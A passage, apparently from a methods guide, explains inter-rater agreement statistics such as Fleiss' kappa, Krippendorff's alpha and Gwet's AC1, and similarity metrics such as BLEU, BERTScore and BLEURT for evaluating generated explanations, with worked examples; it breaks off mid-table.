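where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The table gives the cost at the 75 cents a rating used earlier.

| Ratings per explanation | Reliability of each score | Questions needed | Total ratings | Cost before fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 393 | 786 | $590 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 210 | 1,260 | $945 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 173 | 1,730 | $1,298 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 146 | 2,920 | $2,190 |

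One rating per explanation is the cheapest way to compare the systems, but it leaves the score for any single explanation unreliable. Ten ratings make each score fairly reliable but cost nearly four times as much. A group that wants both a cheap comparison and some reliable scores could collect one rating for most explanations and ten for a random sample.

These numbers are minimums, because the formula leaves out raters' preferences for one system's style. With a cap of 40 ratings per person, the cheapest design needs at least 20 raters, and recruiting more would reduce each rater's influence. If the group can't afford enough questions, it can still run the study, but it should report that a difference of 0.2 points could easily have gone undetected. A nonsignificant result would not show that the systems are equally good.

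## Fleiss' kappa and how to read it

Researchers often report Fleiss' kappa alongside majority-vote scores to show how much the raters agreed beyond chance. Joseph Fleiss introduced the statistic in 1971 for studies in which several raters sort each item into categories.

### The calculation

Suppose *n* raters judge each of *N* items, and $n_{ij}$ of them give item *i* the label *j*. The agreement on one item is the share of rater pairs who gave it the same label:

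$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

The observed agreement $\bar P$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items. For chance agreement, let $p_j$ be the share of all votes that went to label *j*. Two votes drawn at random will both be *j* with probability $p_j^2$, so

$$P_e = \sum_j p_j^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The top of the last fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most there could have been.

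The ten explanations used earlier to illustrate majority voting received 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 votes for "sound" from three raters. The raters were unanimous on seven explanations, so $P_i$ is 1 for each. On each of the other three, only one of the three pairs of raters agreed, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The observed agreement is (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80. Of the 30 votes, 17 were "sound" and 13 were "unsound", which gives a chance agreement of (17/30)² + (13/30)² = 0.509. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509) = 0.59.

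Now suppose the same raters judge ten other explanations. Seven get three votes for "sound" and the other three get two. The raters are again unanimous on seven out of ten, so the observed agreement is still 0.80. But 27 of the 30 votes are now "sound", which raises chance agreement to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11, which means the raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

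### When almost every vote is the same

Kappa is negative for the second set because the three "unsound" votes fell on three different explanations. It would have been 0.26 if two of them had fallen on the same explanation, and 1 if all three had. When one label is rare, kappa depends almost entirely on where the few votes for that label fall.

Kappa also tends to be lower when one label is much more common than the other, even if the raters are equally good (the prevalence effect). The table shows this effect for raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, on sets with different shares of sound explanations.

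| Explanations that are sound | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | "Unsound" votes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 8% |

Feinstein and Cicchetti made the effect widely known in 1990 as a paradox of high agreement and low kappa. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, calls it a well-documented deficiency that researchers put up with for decades. The complaint is reasonable if kappa is meant to measure the raters' skill, since their skill is the same in every row of the table while kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07.

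The case for kappa is that, for yes-or-no votes, it is in effect the single-rater reliability described in the previous section, the share of the variation in votes that comes from differences between items. If 99% of the explanations are sound, the items barely differ, and most of the variation comes from mistakes. The last column shows that 92% of rejections in the bottom row are mistaken, so a low kappa is a good reason to distrust those votes.

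A kappa near zero in a lopsided set therefore doesn't show that the raters are bad, but the data give little evidence that they are good. The votes in the second set could easily have come from three careful people who each wrongly reject one sound explanation in ten, or from three people who click "sound" nine times out of ten without reading. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need to add more unsound explanations.

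Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran into the same problem with real data. They used a language model to label the steps in AI agents' reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis or testing it. Three experts checked the labels from 25 agent runs and accepted nearly all of them. Pairs of experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but their average Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, was only 0.067.

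For one pair of experts who checked the same 542 labels, agreement was 92.1% and kappa was −0.014. The published percentages imply that one expert rejected about 39 labels, the other rejected four, and no label was rejected by both. Ríos-García and colleagues also report a prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.853 and conclude that agreement was substantial. But with two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, so 0.853 only restates an agreement of 92.6%. The study is good evidence that the experts objected to few labels, but they seldom agreed on which ones were wrong, so it is weak evidence that they could recognise a wrong label.

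### Kappa and its relatives

Several other statistics also subtract chance agreement, but they differ in how they estimate it. Fleiss' kappa generalizes Scott's pi, a 1955 statistic for two raters. Both pool everyone's votes to calculate chance agreement, which treats the raters as interchangeable. This suits crowdsourcing, where different workers often rate different items. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses each rater's own label proportions instead, so it needs the same two people to rate every item.

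Suppose two raters judge 100 explanations. The lenient rater passes 80, and the strict one passes 50, all among those 80. They agree on 70. The pooled proportion of passes is 65%, so chance agreement for Scott's pi is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, and pi is 0.34. For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40. If both raters had passed 65 explanations and still agreed on 70, both statistics would have been 0.34. Cohen's kappa is higher when the raters differ in strictness, which is the other paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described.

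Krippendorff's alpha, which several studies described earlier use, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. When labels have no order and every item has the same number of votes, it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is more flexible because researchers can decide how much each disagreement counts. With squared distances, scores of 7 and 8 count as a disagreement of 1, while scores of 1 and 10 count as 81. Cohen's weighted kappa also treats near misses as partial agreement, but it only works for two raters.

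Alpha can also handle missing ratings, as long as the reason they are missing is unrelated to the answers. Researchers who hire a third rater only when the first two disagree break this condition. Suppose half of all explanations are sound and each rater is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The true alpha is 0.16, but alpha calculated from all the votes would be about 0.31, because the third vote always matches one of the first two. Calculating alpha from only the first two votes avoids the problem.

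Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. For two labels, its chance agreement is $2p(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of votes for one of them. This is highest when the votes are evenly split and falls towards zero as they concentrate on one label, whereas chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa rises. The idea is that raters who nearly all choose the same label are probably not guessing.

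The statistics give very different results for the two sets of ten explanations.

| Statistic | 17 of 30 votes "sound" | 27 of 30 votes "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.61 | −0.07 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

*High agreement and high prevalence* (Comoretto, 2017) compared AC1 with Cohen's kappa on real data and concluded that researchers should always use AC1, because its values were plausible and close to the observed agreement. But researchers who want a value close to the observed agreement could simply report the observed agreement. In the second set, AC1 is a respectable 0.76 even though no two raters rejected the same explanation. That figure would badly mislead someone who needs raters to catch unsound reasoning.

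Fleiss' kappa is a reasonable choice for unordered labels when every item has the same number of votes. Krippendorff's alpha is better for ordered scores or missing ratings. Gwet's AC1 can accompany either, but shouldn't replace them when the rare label is the important one.

### Labels, cut-offs and confidence intervals

Many papers describe their kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries. A single scale also can't suit every study, because kappa depends on the number of labels and how common each one is.

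Krippendorff's 1980 scale is stricter. On this scale, agreement of at least 0.80 is good, agreement from 0.67 to 0.80 is tentative, and data below 0.67 should be discarded. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) notes that Krippendorff later treated 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose. The first set of explanations, with a kappa of 0.59, has "moderate" agreement on the more lenient scale but falls below Krippendorff's cutoff for discarding data.

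Most evaluations of generated text would fail Krippendorff's test. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers published between 2008 and 2018, of which only 24 reported any agreement statistic. Five of those 24 used Fleiss' kappa, with values from 0.29 to 0.78 and an average of 0.53.

A verbal label also hides how uncertain the number is. With ten explanations, a large-sample formula gives the kappa of 0.59 a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 1.00, which runs from "slight" to "almost perfect". With 100 explanations and the same mix of votes, the interval would be 0.47 to 0.72. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) points out that a p-value is less useful than a confidence interval because it shows only whether agreement differs from chance, not how precise the estimate is.

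These formulas can fail when one label is rare. For the second set, the same method gives an interval of −0.23 to 0.01, although moving a single "unsound" vote to another explanation would raise kappa to 0.26. The interval also covers only the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of items, so a new group of workers with different habits could give a result outside it.

### Two published values

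Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, tested systems that rewrite a sentence in another style, such as Shakespeare's, while keeping its meaning. For each system, three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 150 sentence pairs, labeling the new sentence a grammatical paraphrase of the original, an ungrammatical paraphrase or not a paraphrase. The researchers used the label that at least two workers chose and collected more votes when all three differed. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.45 across the experiments, a range they described as slight to moderate agreement.

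The rate of agreement that these kappas imply depends on how common each label was. If all three labels were equally common, two workers would have chosen the same label between 42% and 63% of the time. If 80% of the votes were for "not a paraphrase" and the rest were split evenly between the other two labels, the range would be 70% to 81%.

Kappa also counts some disagreements that don't matter for the study's main question. If two workers both see a paraphrase but disagree about its grammar, kappa counts this as a full disagreement. But Krishna and colleagues combined grammatical and ungrammatical paraphrases when they calculated how often a system preserved the meaning. A separate kappa for "paraphrase or not" would have shown how reliable that figure was.

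Agreement was also higher for sentences that were clearly not paraphrases. These came mostly from older systems, so the workers agreed less about the new system's outputs. Even so, Krishna and colleagues report that their system did four to five times better than earlier ones in human evaluations. Random voting errors are unlikely to create a gap that large, so the low kappas are more reason to doubt the exact percentages than to doubt which system was better.

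Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report a higher kappa in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They used GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, to label passages of the text that language models write while working through maths problems. Each of the eight labels described a passage's function, such as recalling a formula, drawing a deduction or doing arithmetic. To check GPT-5's labels, seven people, including three of the researchers, labeled 84 passages, with three people on each. At least two of the three chose the same label for 81 passages, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.666.

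A majority requires only two of the three people to agree, so a majority on 96% of passages does not mean near-complete agreement. All three agreed on only 50 passages, or 60%, and the share of agreeing pairs was about 0.72. Three people choosing at random among eight labels would produce a majority on 34% of passages, and with two labels they would always produce one.

The kappa of 0.666 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but just below Krippendorff's cut-off for discarding data. The confidence interval calculated from the published counts is roughly 0.58 to 0.75. It includes both Krippendorff's cut-off and the lower limit of Landis and Koch's "substantial" range, so neither classification is certain. Uneven label prevalence is not a problem here because the researchers sampled up to 12 passages for each label. In the full data, some labels are much more common than others, so kappa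 could be different there.

The kappa measures how well the human annotators agreed with each other, but the study's main analysis used GPT-5's labels. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 64 passages and disagreed with it on 17. On three others, there was no human majority. The labels also describe what a passage does, not whether it does it correctly, so annotators could unanimously and accurately label a passage "deduction" even if the deduction was invalid.

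### Four inferences to test

A high kappa does not show that the labels are correct, because raters who share a mistake, like the four who accepted the graphite explanation, agree as much as raters who are right. When a question has one right answer, every 2–1 split contains at least one wrong vote, so at least three of the 30 votes in the first set of ten explanations must be wrong. Kappa can therefore show that errors exist, but it can't set an upper limit on their number. James recommends publishing separate evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an outside standard.

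A low kappa does not always make the data useless. It may come from a rare label, from treating near misses on a long scale as complete disagreements, or, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) suggests, from texts too similar in quality for raters to tell apart reliably. Noisy votes can still show which of two systems is better. Suppose 80% of one system's explanations are sound and 50% of another's, and raters are right 70% of the time. They will pass 62% of the first system's explanations and 50% of the second's. Kappa is only 0.11 for the first system and 0.16 for the second, but one rating on each of about 265 explanations per system gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The individual labels would still be too unreliable to use as an answer key.

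Kappa measures agreement between individual votes, not between majority labels. If raters are right 90% of the time and half the explanations are sound, kappa is 0.64. If two separate panels of three rated the same explanations, the kappa between their majority labels would be 0.89. Majority labels may therefore be more reliable than a study's kappa implies, provided the raters don't share errors. Researchers can measure that reliability directly by having a second panel rate some of the items and comparing the two sets of majority labels.

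Kappas from different studies are rarely comparable, even when the researchers use the same statistic. The number of labels alone can change kappa substantially. Amidei and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Ng and others in which people assigned dictionary meanings to nouns. Merging similar meanings cut the average number per noun from 7.6 to 4 and raised average kappa from 0.463 to 0.862, because it made the task easier.

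Agreement also depends on the unit of analysis. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), people marked errors in text generated from structured data. Alpha was 0.37 when the researchers checked whether people had marked the same tokens, which are words or parts of words. But people may agree that a system makes many factual errors without marking the same words. When the researchers instead compared the number of errors in each system's output, agreement was high for some types of error but near zero or negative for misleading statements. A fair comparison of two kappas needs the same items, question and unit, along with confidence intervals.

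### Should researchers demand high agreement?

For judgments of language quality, Amidei and colleagues reject the usual advice to rewrite the instructions until agreement is high. They tried to write guidelines for rating automatically generated questions on points such as grammar and fluency. After three rounds of testing, discussion and revision, people still disagreed in ways that better wording couldn't fix. For example, what sounds natural depends on a reader's education and dialect.

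They worry that researchers can always raise agreement by narrowing the criterion. If the instructions accept only one way of phrasing a question, raters will agree more, but developers who use the ratings will build systems that write less like people. They also cite a study by Sampson and Babarczy in which two experts analysed English grammar using a 449-page set of rules. The experts still disagreed, mostly because the rules were hard to follow consistently, not because they were unclear.

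Amidei and colleagues (2019) recommend reporting a correlation alongside kappa. They suggest Goodman and Kruskal's Gamma, which is based on how often two raters put a pair of items in the same order, leaving out pairs that either rater scored as tied. It is 1 if they always agree on the order and −1 if they never do. For 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4, Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and Gamma was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, one was usually stricter than the others, but they nearly always ranked the descriptions the same way.

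Krippendorff objects to this approach because a correlation shows whether one rater's scores predict another's, not whether they are equal. In the earlier example, the lenient rater passed every explanation that the strict rater passed, so Gamma is 1. But the lenient rater would report that 80% of the explanations are sound, and the strict rater that 50% are. Consistent ranking is enough to compare systems if both raters judge every system, but not to estimate how often explanations are sound. Gamma also ignores ties and tends to be higher than other correlations, as Amidei and colleagues acknowledge, so 0.98 is less impressive than it looks.

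Other researchers have found that better study design can reduce disagreement, even about language quality. *RankME* (2018) had raters judge several texts relative to one another on a continuous scale, which produced significantly more consistent ratings than traditional methods. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) cites a study in which agreement improved when raters had to highlight the words behind their decision. In a 2016 study by Godwin and Piwek, raters discussed the criteria between rounds, and agreement reached 0.94 on one criterion. Amidei and colleagues reply that discussion is impractical with crowds, and that a different group might settle on different standards. That risk is a good reason to test the final instructions on new raters, but the instructions should still be specific.

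Amidei and colleagues are persuasive about fluency and style, where reasonable readers can disagree. Their argument applies much less to questions with a right answer, such as whether graphite is a metal. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* warns that people disagree even on seemingly objective tasks, because raters, data and context differ. A low kappa for soundness is therefore a reason to look closely at the disputed items.

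### What to report beside kappa

Kappa is easier to interpret when readers know how common each label was and how well raters agreed on it. *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) credits Cicchetti and Feinstein with pointing out that researchers may want separate agreement figures for positive and negative answers. One way to calculate them is to take every vote for a label and count how often the other raters of that item chose the same label. The table shows the results for the two sets of ten explanations.

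| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "sound" | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Unanimous explanations | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| Agreement when a rater says "sound" | 82% | 89% |
| Agreement when a rater says "unsound" | 77% | 0% |

The last row shows the problem with the second set, whose raters agreed well about passing explanations but never about rejecting one. Neither the observed agreement nor kappa shows this by itself.

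Researchers should also report the exact name of the statistic, its confidence interval, and the number of items and raters. Of the 24 papers in the 2019 survey that reported agreement, almost none gave the number of items, and three mentioned a kappa without specifying which one. Nine used a statistic that didn't suit their data, such as Fleiss' kappa for numerical scores. If researchers excluded any raters, they should give kappa before and after doing so.

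For a claim about soundness, the most useful additions are the individual votes and the raters' accuracy on the test explanations recommended earlier, reported separately for sound and unsound explanations.

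## How BLEURT and other similarity metrics score text

A similarity metric compares a generated text (the candidate) with a reference. BLEU and ROUGE count the words the two texts share, BERTScore compares the meanings of their words, and BLEURT predicts the rating a person would give the candidate.

### Counting shared words

Suppose the reference is "Graphite conducts electricity because its electrons move freely" and the candidate is "Graphite carries current because its electrons can move freely". The two sentences mean the same thing, but only six of the candidate's nine words appear in the reference.

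BLEU, a metric from 2002, starts with that share, 6/9. It then calculates the shares of matching two-word sequences (3/8), three-word sequences (1/7) and four-word sequences (0/6), and takes the geometric mean of all four. Because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, this accurate candidate gets a BLEU score of 0. BLEU also penalizes candidates shorter than the reference, so a system can't score well by writing only a few safe words.

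BLEU works better on whole test sets, where adding the counts across hundreds of sentences avoids zeros. For single sentences, researchers use sentence BLEU, which smooths the counts. One common method adds 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction except the first, which raises the candidate's score to 0.32. An exact copy of the reference would score 1.

ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries, measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. Six of the reference's eight words appear there, so ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 0.75. ROUGE-2 counts two-word sequences. Three of the reference's seven match, so the score is 0.43. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. That series has six words here, so ROUGE-L is also 0.75. Many programs average each score with the share of the candidate that matches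 the reference.

Both metrics treat "carries current" and "conducts electricity" as a complete mismatch.

### Matching word vectors

BERTScore gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. It uses BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in hidden words. BERT turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The vector for "current" should be closer to the vector for "electricity" in a sentence about wiring than in one about a river.

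BERTScore compares each word of the candidate with every word of the reference and keeps the highest similarity. Suppose the six shared words average 0.9, "carries" matches "conducts" at 0.8, "current" matches "electricity" at 0.8, and the best match for "can" is 0.5. The candidate's nine words then average 0.83. In the other direction, the reference's eight words average 0.88. The usual BERTScore combines the two averages, giving 0.85.

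BERTScore uses a hand-written matching rule, so it needs no human ratings for training, but it also can't learn from them which differences matter most to readers.

### From two texts to a predicted rating

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained BERT itself to predict human ratings. The larger of their two versions scores a candidate in four steps:

1. The program joins the reference and the candidate into one input, with a special marker at the start.
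2. BERT processes both texts together through 24 layers, so the vector for a word in one text can depend on the words in the other.
3. The program takes the vector for the opening marker, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the whole pair.
4. A linear layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant.

The last step is

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{v} + b$$

where **v** is the marker's vector, **W** holds the weights, *b* is the constant and *ŷ* is the predicted rating. Training adjusts the weights, the constant and BERT's own internal values to reduce the average squared difference between predicted and human ratings.

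BLEURT can therefore learn from data what raters reward. But a metric trained on ratings of poor translations from older systems may be unable to rank good ones, and Sellam and colleagues had only a few thousand ratings for some of their tests. They therefore added a training stage that needed no human ratings.

### Practice on altered sentences

For this stage, Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered versions. Each original served as a reference and each altered version as a candidate. They made the changes in three ways:

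- **Filling masked words:** They hid up to 15 words in a sentence and had BERT fill the gaps. The result usually reads well but may mean something else.
- **Back-translation:** Translation models turned the sentence into another language and back into English, which produced paraphrases and some realistic errors.
- **Dropping words:** They deleted random words from about 30% of the altered sentences, to imitate systems whose output breaks off or has gaps.

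BLEURT then learned to predict nine signals for each pair. Three were the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore results. Four were translation models' estimates of how likely each sentence was to be a back-translation of the other, through French or German. Another was an entailment classifier's estimate of whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The last was whether back-translation had produced the altered sentence.

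The researchers then fine-tuned BLEURT on human ratings of translations, using 5,360 ratings for their test on 2017 data, 9,492 for 2018 and 147,691 for 2019.

The extra practice stage helped most when the human ratings used for training were a poor match for the test. In one experiment, Sellam and colleagues trained BLEURT mainly on low-rated translations and tested it on high-rated ones. As the mismatch grew, BLEURT without the practice stage soon did worse than BERTScore and then worse than sentence BLEU. The version with the practice stage fell behind only in the most extreme case, which used 11.9% of the training data.

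The BERTScore, entailment and back-translation signals improved the results on 2017 data, but learning to predict BLEU and ROUGE made the results slightly worse. The researchers kept the BLEU and ROUGE signals in case they helped on other tasks.

### Why the scores have no absolute meaning

BLEURT's score comes from a linear layer, which can output any number, so the score has no fixed minimum or maximum. Even an exact copy of the reference may not score 1. The scale comes from the ratings used in training, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the text is correct or that 60% of readers would approve of it.

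A metric's scale can be arbitrary. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained a later Google metric on two kinds of human rating. The same model gives either a score out of 100, where higher is better, or a number of penalty points, where lower is better, depending on which type of score the input names.

The score also depends on the reference, and the same candidate may score higher against one with similar wording. When Sellam and colleagues had several references for a text, they used the highest score. Two systems' BLEURT scores are comparable if both systems answered the same questions and the scores are based on the same references and the same version of the metric. Researchers can't take a cutoff from another study and count every text above it as good.

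### How researchers test a metric

Sellam and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare BLEURT's scores with human ratings. Across pairs of translations, tau is the share that the metric and the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely, 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

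The test data were news translations into English from the metrics contest at WMT, the annual translation competition. The table shows tau for each year, averaged over seven source languages.

| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore, recommended version | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without the practice stage | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
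| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

If there are no ties, BLEURT's tau of 0.625 means it ordered about 81% of pairs as the raters did, compared with 66% for sentence BLEU. In 2018, the figures were 68% and 61%. BLEURT led BERTScore by much less than it led BLEU, and it tied with BERTScore on the contest's official measure for 2019.

The 2018 figures could have fallen even if the metrics were no worse. The contest's organisers reported that the 2018 and 2019 ratings were noisier, while the 2017 ratings were unusually reliable because each translation had 15 ratings. Noise limits how closely any metric can correlate with the ratings. If single-rater reliability is 0.3, a metric that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible raters would have a correlation of only 0.55 with one rater's scores, but 0.93 with the mean of 15. Translation systems had also improved, and good translations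 are harder to rank than a mixture of good and bad ones.

### Judging systems and judging single texts

A metric can rank systems very well but individual texts poorly. To compute a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's metric scores and human ratings over the test set, then correlate the averages. For an item-level correlation, they correlate the metric scores and human ratings of individual texts.

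*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports both system-level and text-level correlations for BLEURT-20, a later, multilingual version of BLEURT. Eleven systems had each translated 1,955 Czech texts into Ukrainian. The system-level correlation was 0.981. The correlation across the 11 translations of a single text, averaged over all the texts, was 0.240.

The gap is large because averaging reduces random errors. If a metric is typically off by 10 points on one text, its average over 1,955 texts will be off by only about 0.2 points, provided the errors are independent. Averaging does not remove errors that favour one system's style, just as it would not remove a rater's preference for one system.

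System-level correlations can also be misleading because they depend on so few systems. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on ten systems' translations of slang, idioms, poetry and literature. From English to Chinese, BLEURT had a system-level correlation of 0.825, but its rank correlation, which considers only the order of the systems, was 0.176. A likely cause is that one or two systems were much weaker than the rest, which raised the first correlation, while BLEURT could barely rank the others.

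A high system-level correlation therefore supports using a metric to compare systems like those in the test, but not to accept or reject individual explanations.

### Tasks beyond translation

*BEAMetrics* (Scialom and Hill, 2021) compared metrics with human ratings on 11 datasets, most of them from tasks other than translation. The table shows the correlation between metric scores and human ratings of correctness on five of these datasets, using all available references.

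| Task | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing data in words | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Simplifying sentences | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Summarising news (expert ratings) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Answering general questions | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Answering questions about images | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Every metric tracked correctness weakly on the last three tasks and much better on the first two, although the simplification figures come from only 162 texts. The paper reports averages of 0.12 to 0.14 over all 11 datasets, which are too low because it divides each total by 32 instead of 11. The correct averages range from 0.35 for BLEU to 0.42 for BLEURT.

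Scialom and Hill suggest two reasons why some tasks are harder to score. A good simplification must stay close to the original sentence, while a question may have several good answers with different meanings. Checking an answer can also require knowledge that is in neither the question nor the reference. This problem applies to explanations and proofs too. The human ratings used to train BLEURT had come only from translation. ROUGE did better on general questions, perhaps because many of the answers are names or dates, which can reasonably be checked by matching words.

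For the news summaries, the number of three-word phrases in a summary that were not in the article predicted correctness better than any similarity metric. Experts judged summaries with more of these phrases less correct, with a correlation of −0.35. The ratings measured whether a summary agreed with its article, and a system that copies phrases from the article has fewer chances to introduce errors. BLEURT compares the summary with a reference and does not use the article.

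### BLEURT-20 and newer metrics

BLEURT-20 is still a competitive metric for translation, though no longer the best. Gao and colleagues report item-level correlations for 25 to 35 metrics on each of six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. BLEURT-20 ranked between third and eighth on all six. A version of COMET, which uses the original text as well as the reference, beat it on five, and a version of Google's MetricX beat it on four.

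Like BLEURT, the newer metric MetricX-25 is a language model fine-tuned to predict human ratings, but it is based on Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, and reads the text being translated. It can work without a reference translation. Juraska and colleagues found it clearly better than the previous year's version at ranking individual translations, but the results for ranking translation systems were mixed.

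How similarity metrics compare with model judges depends on the level of evaluation and the kind of text. In the 2025 WMT contest, large language models did well at the system level, but standard reference-based metrics beat them at the item level (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

Tian and colleagues found the opposite for slang, idioms and literary language. The overall score in their table is the average of 12 measures of agreement with human ratings at both levels, multiplied by 100. GEMBA-DA is a model judge that scores a translation without a reference.

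| Metric | Overall | Item-level correlation, Chinese to English | Item-level correlation, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 64.9 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| BLEURT | 56.5 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| COMET | 69.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MetricX-24 | 56.2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GEMBA-DA | 77.2 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

BLEURT and MetricX-24 scored below BLEU overall, mainly because their rankings of English-to-Chinese systems were poor. The references may have affected this result. For most texts, people made the reference by choosing the best of five translations by Google's Gemini and editing it if necessary, which could favour systems that write like Gemini.

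The same researchers also tested ordinary text translated from English to German, where MetricX-23 had an item-level correlation of 0.585, compared with 0.429 for GEMBA-MQM, another model judge. A fine-tuned metric therefore seems better for text like its training data, and a model judge for text that is very different.

### Using a metric to save human ratings

Researchers don't have to choose between a metric and human raters. Gao and colleagues studied prediction-powered evaluation, which combines a small set of human ratings with a large set of metric scores. Suppose people rate two systems' answers to 100 questions and a metric scores the answers to those questions and 2,000 others. The estimate of system A's lead over system B is

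$$\lambda\, m_{\text{other}} + \left(h_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\, m_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where *h* is A's average lead in the human ratings, *m* is its lead in the metric scores, and *λ* is the weight given to the metric. If people put A ahead by 0.30 points on the 100 questions, while the metric puts it ahead by 0.10 on those and 0.06 on the rest, a weight of 1 gives 0.06 + (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.26. The metric's scores suggest that the 100 questions happened to suit A, so the estimate falls slightly.

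If the metric's bias towards A is the same everywhere, it cancels out because the formula adds it once and subtracts it once. The best weight depends on how closely the metric tracks the human ratings. If it doesn't track them at all, the best weight is zero and the result depends on the human ratings alone.

Relying on the metric alone is much riskier than combining it with human ratings. When Gao and colleagues used only scores from a GEMBA model judge, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time. The combined method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

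However, the metrics would save only a modest share of human ratings. When there are many more unrated texts than rated ones, that share is about the square of the correlation between the metric's and the raters' score differences on the same texts. Halving the number of ratings would take a correlation of 0.71. Averaged over pairs of systems, BLEURT-20 would save 5% to 14% of the ratings, depending on the dataset. The best metric for each dataset would save 9% to 19%, and BLEU 0.3% to 4%. On the Czech texts, BLEURT-20 would save only 11%, despite a system-level correlation of 0.981.

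The method also needs enough human ratings to estimate the weight. In simulations with 20 rated texts, the standard test found a difference between equally good systems up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that stays close to 5%.

All six datasets contain translations, so the savings for explanations are unknown. If BLEURT-20 cut the 786 ratings in the cheapest study planned earlier by 11%, the group would need 86 fewer ratings and save about $65. But BLEURT-20 needs a reference for every question it scores, including the thousands that nobody rates. WMT already had those references. A group that had to pay people to write them would probably spend far more than $65.

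## Why similarity to a reference does not show that reasoning is sound

The research group with the graphite explanation could skip the raters, have an expert write a good explanation for each question, and use BLEURT to compare the system's explanations with the expert's. A high score would show that an explanation resembles the expert's, but an unsound explanation can do that too. A sound explanation can also look quite different from the expert's.

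### The missing premises

Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions*, trained language models to draw conclusions from premises. In one of their test items, the reference conclusion is "RSA lets people exchange messages securely". The table shows this conclusion with its original premises, then with one premise changed.

| | Original premises | One premise changed |
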